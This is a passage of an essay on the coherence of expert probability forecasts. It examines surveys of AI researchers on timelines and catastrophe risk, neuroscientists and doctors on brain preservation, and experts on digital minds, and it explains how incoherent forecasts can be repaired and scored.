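Adamczewski also pooled the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions into one 2023 forecast, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. This forecast averages over two groups who may have had different events in mind, and perhaps few respondents in either group believed the 2073 date.

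### Should a forecaster see the next revision coming?

The 50% date for HLMI has moved closer in every survey since the first, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. This trend may not mean that researchers keep underestimating AI or that they should make their dates earlier now.

If a forecaster is coherent over time, their probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI by 2045 a 30% chance and expects next year's evidence to move her to either 50% or 20%. These average to 30% only if she gives the rise a one-in-three chance. If she thinks a rise is more likely than that, her present forecast is too low and she should raise it now.

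You can sometimes predict the direction of your own next revision, so the rule that you should not be able to, as it is often put, is slightly too strong. Suppose the same researcher sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would raise her estimate to 75%, and a 90% chance of an uneventful year that would lower it to 25%. She will probably revise downwards, but the average is still 30% because the rare rise is much larger than the likely fall.

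The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the principle into a test in 2021. They measure a forecaster's movement by adding up the squares of the changes in probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

E[Σ(change in p)²] = E[p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end].

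In the example with the breakthrough, both sides of the equation equal 0.0225. Over many questions, forecasters who swing back and forth too much will show more movement than the equation predicts, and those who react too slowly and creep in one direction will show less. A single sequence of forecasts is weak evidence of either error, because the equation holds only on average.

The AI Impacts surveys can't be used for this test because each round went to a new sample. The 2022 survey covered researchers from two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues. The people in the 2023 sample who had published at the original two held very similar views to the rest, so the wider sampling probably doesn't explain the thirteen-year change in the forecast date between those rounds. Other changes in who responded could still affect the date, because in 2016, 2022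 and 2023 researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In the latest round only 10% of those invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The trend toward earlier dates is also weaker than it looks. The HLMI date moved earlier by 1, 13 and 5 years, but if moves in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 and 18 years earlier in the next two surveys. For 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later surveys gave later dates.

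The large move came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A coherent forecaster who hadn't expected such a capable system should have revised their forecast. The jump was too large to be chance (p = 0.0001 for HLMI, in the test on the fixed-probability answers). The 50% date also moved earlier, whereas without news a coherent forecaster would expect it to drift later, because every year without HLMI rules out the earliest dates.

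The changes in forecasts show that researchers in 2023 and 2024 found AI's progress more impressive than researchers in 2022 had, but not that anyone could have predicted the changes or that the next one will be in the same direction. Someone would have to ask the same people about the same deadline repeatedly to find that out.

### Four questions about catastrophe

The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, partly because it may be small. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about it in four ways. They asked everyone to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They then asked each person one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

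| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

AI Impacts concludes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a median of at least 5% is robust across the questions. The medians alone support this conclusion, but there are two problems with the details.

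Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, twice that of the other group. This resembles the result in Istanbul, where forecasters thought a diplomatic break more likely when the question named an invasion as its cause, but the evidence here is much weaker. The shares who gave at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. Because people favour round numbers, a group's median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of its members give at least 10%, so this small difference was enough to double the median.

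The same thing seems to have happened between surveys. On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, according to Portfolio, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Saying that researchers doubled their estimate of the risk would be accurate for the median but misleading about how much their views changed overall.

The means are also hard to reconcile. The average probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI. The same people answered both questions, so some must have given the second a higher probability than the first. They can defend this if they think that AI less capable than HLMI might cause the catastrophe, or that permanent disempowerment need not be extremely bad. But those views would have to explain an average gap of seven percentage points. The format probably explains some of the gap.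 Support theory predicts that people will give a disaster a lower probability when the question also lists the good and neutral outcomes and the answers have to add up to 100%.

These differences are small compared with the disagreement among the researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the 2023 answers to the general question with those of 241 language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A median of 5% or 10% does not represent such a divided group well, whichever of the four wordings is used.

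### Percentages and long odds

All four questions ask for a percentage and give no examples of how likely other rare events are. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked different groups of college-educated members of the public to estimate existential risks from AI, using a different question format for each group. The groups' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of low-probability events.

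Both formats can influence people's answers. On a percentage scale, 1% can feel like the smallest sensible answer, so someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may still exaggerate its chance ten-thousandfold. A list of very rare events may suggest that extinction is one of them. The result shows that these members of the public had no stable number in mind, but it doesn't show which of their answers was closer to the truth.

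Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, although familiarity with AI and with numbers may protect them. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If experience with small probabilities just made people's estimates smaller, these researchers would be expected to give lower probabilities. But people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it, so the correlation doesn't show how researchers would answer in the other format. An experiment with one extra version of the question could show this.

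### A share mistaken for a probability

Careless reporting can change the meaning of a forecast after experts have given it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

One question described scenarios for the state of AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario most closely matched reality. This method uses a later vote by the panel to settle questions that have no objective answer. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first presented this figure as an ordinary probability. After a critic who writes as titotal objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute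 corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the forum, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. By then the first version had spread, and in December 2025 Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote on his technology blog that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

The two statements can differ a great deal. Suppose one expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. She sees no chance that at least half the panel will choose it. Another expert thinks there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will, so her expected share is also 23%. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and we can't tell from the published figure where in that range the panel's views lie.

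### Eighteen risks above 10%

A different difficulty with lists of risks is how to combine the numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They rated 24 risks over three rounds. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years, assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a civilisation.

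For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10%. Among the five risks with the highest average severity it was:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
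| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

These five add up to 89.9%, and the other thirteen bring the total for all 18 risks to at least 219.9%. A total above 100% isn't incoherent here, because several of the AI catastrophes could happen together, unlike the outcomes that the doctors in Tel Aviv judged. One event could also count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

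A reader will naturally want to know the chance of at least one catastrophe. For a coherent forecaster with these probabilities, it can't be lower than the largest of them or higher than their sum:

max(p₁, …, p₁₈) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + p₁₈).

The lower limit is 21.5% and the upper limit is 100%. The chance would be 21.5% if all the other catastrophes could happen only as part of one caused by dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, it would be at least

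1 − (0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834 × 0.872 × 0.9¹³) ≈ 91%.

Multiplying the figures to get a 91% chance of disaster by 2030 assumes that the risks are independent, an assumption the experts did not make. It is a poor one, because many of the risks stem from the same powerful systems and the same race between developers. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

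Even the lower limit should be read with care, because experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field. Each average therefore comes from a different group, and the averages need not be coherent with one another. The 21.5% figure comes from specialists in dangerous capabilities, and the whole panel might have given a lower one.

The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different events. An expert on false information might have had a $100 billion loss in mind, and an expert on weapons a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Forecasts so far apart need not contradict each other, because far fewer disasters would meet the stricter definitions.

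To learn the experts' probability of at least one catastrophe, researchers would have to ask the whole panel for it directly, using one definition of catastrophe. The researchers would also have to decide whether to show the list of 24 risks first. If AI experts behave like the mechanics and the doctors, they will give a higher probability with the list than without it.

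## Do experts' forecasts follow from what they believe about the underlying science?

An expert's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still conflict with what the expert believes about the underlying science. A neuroscientist who thinks the brain stores memories in its wiring has some reason to expect that a complete map of the wiring would contain them. If she gives that a low probability, she should be able to say what is missing from the map. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories and whether anyone could in theory recover them from a preserved brain, so their answers can be checked for this kind of conflict.

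### Preserving a brain and copying it

Many of the questions concerned a method called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Technicians pump an aldehyde (a chemical fixative) through the brain's blood vessels, where it links neighbouring molecules and so locks the tissue in place. They then add a kind of antifreeze and store the brain at a very low temperature. All activity stops and the electrical and chemical gradients disappear, but the cells, their connections and probably most of the larger molecules stay in place. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) report in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that the company that developed the method won prizes for preserving the wiring of a rabbit's brain and later a pig's. Nobody has yet preserved a whole human brain that well.

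No existing technology can undo the fixation, so supporters of the method hope to save the information in the brain rather than the living organ. One way to use that information would be a whole brain emulation, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues define as a digital version that copies the brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. They told respondents to assume perfect preservation because they wanted to learn where people think memories are stored, separately from how much people trust the technicians' skill.

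In the autumn of 2024, the researchers emailed two groups. The first was "engram experts", people who had published on the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain, and 33 of the 273 reached replied (12%). The second was people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7%). These response rates are low, but the researchers told recipients only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so an interest in brain preservation probably didn't determine who opened it.

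### From a belief about memory to a forecast

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their memories, which is good reason to think that something stable stores them. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) write in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, although conclusive evidence is still missing.

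Yet the neuroscientists gave a median probability of only 41% that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. At first sight, this is inconsistent with their own theory.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing two different quantities. The 70.5% is a share of people, and someone who is 60% sure of the statement can tick "agree". Some who agreed commented that it could "go either way". The other part disappears once the forecast is broken into steps. Suppose a neuroscientist gives a 75% chance that memories lie mainly in connections and synaptic strengths. If they do, she gives an 80% chance that the preserved brain keeps the relevant details, and if it keeps them, a 70% chance that someone could read a memory from them without having recorded the living brain. By the multiplication rule, the chance that all three hold is

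0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42.

She accepts the majority view and thinks every step is likely, but ends up almost exactly at the median.

The 42% is only the lowest forecast that fits these numbers, because memories might be recoverable even if the majority view is wrong. Someone who thinks that molecules inside the cell store memories can still expect the aldehyde to hold those molecules in place. If our neuroscientist gives decoding a 20% chance if the majority view is wrong, her forecast rises to 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.47. Any forecast from 42% to 67% would be coherent, depending on the chance she gives. The researchers didn't ask for the conditional probabilities, so their results show that the belief and the forecast are compatible, but not that anyone reasoned this way.

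A tighter test uses another survey question, on whether someone with sufficiently advanced science could read at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of the whole brain that included its biomolecules. Of the respondents, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. A preserved brain can't contain more structural information than a perfect snapshot, so anyone who thinks the snapshot contains too little should also give the preserved brain a low probability. Respondents who were more doubtful about the snapshot did tend to give the preserved brain a lower probability (a rank correlation of 0.47).

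At least about a quarter of respondents must have agreed that memories are mainly in the connections and synapses without agreeing that a snapshot would be enough to read a memory. When they chose what else might be necessary, 46.5% picked measurements of changing neural activity, and 43% picked information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare their questions to asking electrical engineers about recovering data from a hard drive with the power off. If the data are in the structure, they should still be there. An engineer can read the drive because she knows the file format, and nobody knows the brain's. But the question told respondents to assume the necessary scientific knowledge, so this can't fully explain why some doubt that a memory could be read from a snapshot of the brain. A sceptic needs a stronger reason. Each brain may use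 its wiring in its own way, so that the same pattern of synapses means different things in different animals and only recordings from this animal would reveal which. Or the part of a memory that isn't in the synapses might be essential for reading the rest. Both positions are consistent with believing that memories are stored primarily in synapses. I expect fewer people to hold them than to doubt the snapshot out of a general sense that brains are complicated, but the published figures can't separate these groups.

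### Two camps

Few answers were close to the median of 41%. The answers peaked near 75% and near 10%, and a statistical test supported there being more than one peak (p = 0.011). Someone who gives each of the three steps in the chain a 90% chance arrives at 73%. Someone who gives reading a memory without recordings only a 15% chance, but keeps the 75% and 80% for the other two steps, arrives at 9%. Disagreement about that one step could therefore explain most of the gap between the two groups.

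A large group of the neuroscientists think preservation is extremely unlikely to work, and the question was about whether information would survive, not whether anyone could be revived. Readers have nevertheless treated the result as the profession's view. The forum post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* calls it a very important update for people who had thought preservation extremely unlikely to work.

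Respondents also predicted what other participants would answer, and these predictions correlated strongly with their own estimates (0.76). Some correlation is reasonable, because your own opinion is evidence of what people with similar training think. A correlation this strong suggests that many in each camp didn't realise how large the other camp was.

### Extraction and emulation

An emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memory behaviour needs more information than decoding a few memories does. It would also let researchers decode those memories, by putting the emulated mouse in a maze and seeing where it turns. So each respondent should consider emulation from a preserved brain no more likely than extraction of some memories. The median probabilities were 40% for emulation and 41% for extraction, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.52.

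The forecasts appear coherent in aggregate, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues do not report a comparison of each respondent's own answers. The medians and the correlation cannot replace that comparison, as an example with three imaginary respondents shows.

| | Extraction of some memories | Emulation | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 10% | 40% | No |
| Respondent 2 | 41% | 5% | Yes |
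| Respondent 3 | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Median | 41% | 40% | |

The medians match the survey's, and the rank correlation is 0.5, but Respondent 1 has broken the rule. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that respondents followed it. If everyone rated emulation 20 points above extraction, the correlation would be perfect, but every respondent would be incoherent. The researchers kept potentially contradictory answers to avoid selecting among respondents, and they published the individual responses, so anyone could count how many people broke the rule.

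The median for emulation rose to 62% when respondents could assume detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. An increase makes sense, since extra data can't make the task harder, and it fits the complaint that a static structure is not enough. But the new wording also let respondents assume that the structural map was fine enough to capture whatever matters for memory, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

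The dates are harder to reconcile with these probabilities. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a human brain emulation by 2125 and a 90% chance by 2200. Taken at face value, these dates imply that at least half of the respondents were 90% confident that someone will eventually build one. Those respondents should therefore have been at least 90% confident that it is possible. If a full map plus recordings is the most anyone could have to work with, the 62% should have been about 90%.

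Some respondents may have had other kinds of data in mind, or a looser definition of "emulation"; several called that term ambiguous. Asking for dates at 10%, 50% and 90% confidence may also have encouraged confident answers, as it perhaps did in the surveys of AI researchers. Respondents could choose "never", but they may have been reluctant to do so for the 90% date when the list also offered a series of years.

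### Does knowing more about memory change the answer?

The median estimate for extraction was 30% among engram experts and 50% in the conference group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the smaller group had only 33 people, so a real gap of 20 points could easily go undetected, and the result does not show that the two groups agree.

The whole sample provides stronger evidence. The extraction forecast correlated at −0.08 with self-rated expertise in memory storage, −0.01 with expertise in brain preservation and 0.14 with expertise in neural modelling, and none of these correlations was significant. About 230 people completed the survey, so a strong relationship would have shown up. Laboratory researchers and theorists didn't clearly differ either, so there is no sign that either training pushes people towards one answer, although experiments on mental set test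 that more directly. Older respondents gave somewhat lower probabilities. People with more expertise in memory storage also gave lower probabilities for emulation without recordings, but that effect was small.

The forecasts depend more on a person's theory of memory than on their self-rated expertise. One explanation is that nobody has studied the disputed step. Knowing how to label and reactivate the cells that hold a mouse's memory doesn't tell a researcher whether a dead brain's structure would reveal what the memory was. Another explanation is that people rate their own expertise badly. Either way, discarding the less expert answers wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two camps don't divide by expertise.

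### Doctors and cryopreservation specialists

The same three researchers then surveyed 334 American doctors through Sermo, an online platform for healthcare workers, and Zeleznikow-Johnston describes the results in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* The doctors read about a case in which a team preserved an elderly patient within minutes of cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies confirmed that the brain was intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that the patient could eventually be revived. When asked a looser question, 27.9% found some form of revival plausible and 47% found it implausible.

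The doctors' median of 25% should be lower than the neuroscientists' 41%, because revival requires both that the information survives and that a technology can use it. Accepting both medians implies about a 61% chance of revival if the memories survive (0.25 ÷ 0.41). That is rather optimistic about a technology that doesn't exist, but no single person gave both numbers, and the doctors were judging whether revival could happen, not whether anyone would carry it out.

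Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that the specialties' medians stayed between 20% and 30%, with neurosurgeons slightly more optimistic than others. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* gives the neurosurgeons a median of 72% for the preservation of critical psychological information. These accounts can't both be right if they describe the same question. According to Refractor, a science news site, 184 of the doctors were specialists. Zeleznikow-Johnston warns that the survey was too small to detect subtle differences between specialties.

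He told epocrates, a medical reference service, that doctors who have thought about preservation and regularly sit with dying patients tend to be more receptive to it. But palliative care doctors, whose job is to care for such patients, were slightly more pessimistic than average about whether preservation would work. A doctor can be sympathetic to a patient's wish for preservation and still expect it to fail.

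Specialists in cryopreservation were more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 46 people who work or have worked in the field, and 22 replied. Of these, 81% agreed with the statement about connections and synapses that 70.5% of the neuroscientists had accepted. On average, the respondents gave a 38% chance that current methods would lose the essential information even under ideal conditions, which leaves 62% for success. Their average probability that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 was also 62%.

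Emulation can revive someone only if the information survived, so 62% is the highest probability that a coherent group could give to revival by emulation. To reach that limit, the specialists would have to think that emulation is certain to work on any adequately preserved brain. This is a little less extreme than it sounds, because respondents had to imagine a future in which any practical technology was available. The best-preserved patient may also have better odds than the person they considered in the question about failure.

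That question listed eleven ways in which preservation could fail, including distance from a provider, a bankrupt organisation and human extinction. For each, respondents gave the probability that it would be fatal if everything else worked out. Multiplying the eleven average chances of success gives about 2%, but McKenzie and colleagues warn against doing this because the risks are correlated. Multiplication is valid when each probability assumes only that the earlier steps succeeded, as in the chain for memory, but here each assumes that all the others did. Suppose two safeguards always work or fail together, with a 50% chance of working. Each is certain to work if the other does, so the product is 100%, although the true chance is 50%. The eleven averages show only that overall success can't be more likely than 62%.

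People who chose to work in cryopreservation were always likely to believe in it, and some of the authors work for companies or charities that offer it. These interests extend to the survey of neuroscientists. In their preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose a grant from CryoDAO, a research association whose board includes Kendziorra. Kendziorra also runs a preservation company, and McKenzie works for a preservation charity. Zeleznikow-Johnston says he wants preservation to work. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, and the two larger surveys have public data. The survey of neuroscientists also found a sceptical camp, which a biased survey would not be designed to find. But independent researchers have not yet repeated any of the three surveys.

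### From possible minds to minds by 2100

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) covers a longer chain of beliefs. It reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, along with seven professional forecasters. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, and participants considered only those with roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. Digital minds can exist only if they are possible, and the deadline rule applies to the dates, so the probabilities should fall at each step from "possible" to an early date.

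| Digital minds are ... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| possible in principle | 90% | 86.4% |
| created at some time | 73% | 70.7% |
| created by 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |
| created by 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| created by 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| created by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |

Experts' forecasts do follow from what they believe about the underlying science. On average, participants gave an 86.4% chance that digital minds are possible, a 70.7% chance that they will ever be created, and a 62.6% chance that they will be created by 2100. These means imply about an 82% chance that someone will create digital minds if they are possible, and an 89% chance that this happens by 2100 if it ever does. Participants' comments explain some of the decline. Many mentioned a catastrophe happening first, and others mentioned regulation or a deliberate choice not to build such systems.

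However, giving answers in the right order is weak evidence of careful thought. One participant described starting from the probability that digital minds will ever exist and choosing a slightly lower number for 2100. This guarantees that the two answers are consistent, but it adds no information about the next 75 years.

Caviola and Saad also compared each participant's answers with one another, which the neuroscientists' survey did not do. Participants gave the probability that digital minds will ever exist and later, in the same sitting, divided 100% among four outcomes: a machine learning system comes first, a brain simulation does, some other system does, or nobody ever creates one. The probability of "never" should equal 100% minus the earlier answer. The discrepancy was within five percentage points for 69.5% of participants, which Caviola and Saad call reasonable coherence, and larger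 for the rest.

On average, participants gave "never" 24.5% in the list, compared with the 29.3% their earlier answers implied. Support theory predicts this drop because the list splits the creation of digital minds into three routes. One participant noticed the effect while considering brain emulation, and began to think that their earlier estimate of the chance that digital minds are possible had covered only machine learning and was too low.

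Participants were less successful at predicting their own group's median answer for digital minds by 2040. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of this prediction.

| Group | Participants | Average prediction | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
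| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The true medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%, but four of the five groups guessed about a third. The philosophers' accuracy may therefore be partly luck, since their group's median happened to be near the common guess. Only the AI specialists' error was clearly larger than chance would produce, and there were too few forecasters to test. People who predicted their peers well didn't hold reliably different views about digital minds.

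Caviola and Saad suggest that people may keep short timelines to themselves, so their colleagues underestimate how common such timelines are. They also suspect that the survey attracted people who find digital minds especially likely or important, and that participants didn't allow for this. If the AI specialists were thinking of their whole field and not just the colleagues who took part, their guess of 32% may be closer to the field's opinion than the 50% the survey recorded.

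## Are coherent forecasters more accurate, and can incoherent forecasts be repaired?

Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey contradicted themselves about how likely it is that digital minds will ever exist. Contradictions like this always reduce a forecaster's accuracy, and a short calculation can remove them. It is harder to say how much the correction improves accuracy, or whether people who contradict themselves less also know more about the future.

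### A guaranteed improvement

The engineer in the betting example gave a probability of 0.6 both to having a commercial fusion plant by 2045 and to not having one. Exactly one of these will turn out true, so her Brier scores will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. If she had given each 0.5, they would add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. She can tell today that the second pair will get a lower, and therefore better, score without learning anything more about fusion.

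De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result to every proper scoring rule, which they define as a continuous rule that gives people their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Under any such rule, a coherent set scores better than any other set in at least one possible outcome, so no alternative is certain to beat it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that the proof assumes the total score is the sum of the scores for the separate questions.

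For the Brier score, the reason is geometric. On a graph with the probability of the plant on one axis and the probability of no plant on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The engineer's forecast, (0.6, 0.6), lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The step to that point meets the line at a right angle, so it brings her closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras' theorem, her score improves by the squared length of the step, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more questions, the line becomes a flat-sided shape with one corner for each possible outcome, and the score improves by at least the squared length of the step.

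The guarantee covers only the total score, so a single forecast can get worse. If the plant opens, the engineer's score on "plant" worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, while her score on "no plant" improves from 0.36 to 0.25. An investor who reads only her forecast for the plant would have been better off with her original, incoherent forecast.

The benefit of coherence also depends on the scoring rule. Absolute error, the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, is not proper. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, but 0.47 if she exaggerates to 0.65. On this measure, the engineer's two pairs each have a total error of 1.0, so coherence does not improve her score.

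### Finding the nearest coherent set

Coherentisation replaces a set of incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set. If the stated probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, the repaired ones y₁, …, yₙ are the coherent set that minimises

(y₁ − p₁)² + … + (yₙ − pₙ)².

Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three reactor designs, exactly one of which will be the first to supply commercial power. These add up to 1.2, and subtracting a third of the excess from each gives the nearest coherent set, about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. Her total Brier score, where lower is better, falls by about 0.013 whichever design wins. But the repair doesn't help her decide which design to favour, and that affects her score much more. The repaired forecasts score 0.49 if her favourite wins and 0.89 if her least favoured design does, a difference thirty times as large as the gain from the repair.

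Taking the same amount from every figure can also reduce small probabilities to zero. The physicians in Tel Aviv gave a 67-year-old heart-attack patient average probabilities of 14%, 26%, 55% and 69% for four exclusive outcomes. The nearest coherent set is about 0%, 9%, 38% and 52%, which gives him no chance of dying in hospital. An expert's 1% for a catastrophe could become 0% in the same way. The total Brier score still improves whichever outcome occurs. But the logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty when an event happens after a forecast of 0%. The theorem guarantees a better coherent set under that rule as well, but it is a different set.

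Scaling all four figures down in proportion would leave about 9% for death in hospital, but this method lacks the guarantee and can make the Brier score worse. For example, it would change probabilities of 0.9 for an event and 0.3 for its negation to 0.75 and 0.25. If the event happened, the total Brier score would worsen from 0.10 to 0.125.

The calculation becomes hard when there are many events, because n yes-or-no events can turn out in up to 2ⁿ ways, which is more than a billion for just 30 events. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note that a panel may have hundreds of members forecasting thousands of events. They simplify the calculation by repairing a few related forecasts at a time, and they repeat the process until the changes become negligible.

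Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2035, 30% by 2045 and 20% by 2055. Repairing the first two forecasts by averaging them gives 40%, 40% and 20%. Repairing the last two then gives 40%, 30% and 30%, so the first two break the deadline rule again. Further rounds bring all three figures towards 33%, the nearest coherent set. No step moves the forecasts further from any coherent set, and the actual outcome, written as a list of ones and zeros, is coherent. The total Brier score therefore never gets worse.

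The same method can pool a panel's forecasts. It treats everyone's answers as one large set and finds the nearest coherent probabilities for all the events. The result is always coherent, and it equals the plain average if every expert is coherent and answers every question. For the optimist who gave a technology 60% by 2035 and the pessimist who gave it 20% by 2045, each answering only one question, the method assigns 40% to both dates. This removes the contradiction but can't recover the missing information, since the averages would have been 35% for 2035 and 45% for 2045 if both experts had answered both questions.

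### Incoherence as a weight

The distance that a person's forecasts have to move is a natural measure of how incoherent they were. An analyst can use it to give less weight to people who contradict themselves more. One common formula is

weight = e^(−β × distance),

where β sets how severe the penalty is. With β at zero, everyone counts equally. The method needs only two logically related forecasts from each person, whereas weighting experts by their answers to test questions requires extra questions with known answers.

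Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts who consider whether the next pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 0.5 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. The nearest coherent pairs, which sum to 1, are 0.7 and 0.3 for Amira and 0.3 and 0.7 for Benito, so the plain average gives a 2019 pandemic a 50% chance. But Amira's figures had to move a distance of 0.28 and Benito's only 0.14. A weighted average can therefore give Amira less weight, and a parameter, β, sets how much less. The result is 49% with β at 1, 38% with β at 10, and 30% with β at 100, which is the same as Benito's corrected forecast. The right β can't be worked out from the two experts' answers, so an analyst has to choose it by trying different values on questions with known answers, and the chosen value may not suit new ones.

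### Does it work on people?

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked undergraduates for the probabilities of simple and compound weather events. No student's answers were coherent, and the nearest coherent probabilities were reliably more accurate than the original answers on a squared-error score. The direction of this result was expected, because the theorem guarantees an improvement over the whole set of answers even for students who know nothing about the weather.

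No theorem establishes whether coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones. Collins and colleagues write that several studies between 1987 and 1994 found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy, but those studies were too small to detect one reliably. Their coherence measures also allowed opposite errors to cancel, so someone whose probabilities added up to 120% on one topic and 80% on another could look perfectly coherent. Later studies, including one on predictions of the 2011 baseball season's winner, did find correlations.

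In 2017 Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported that superforecasters did better than other forecasters on measures of logical coherence. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, so the result is evidence that accurate forecasters tend to be coherent, but not that coherence made them accurate. They may take more care over every answer, which would improve both accuracy and coherence.

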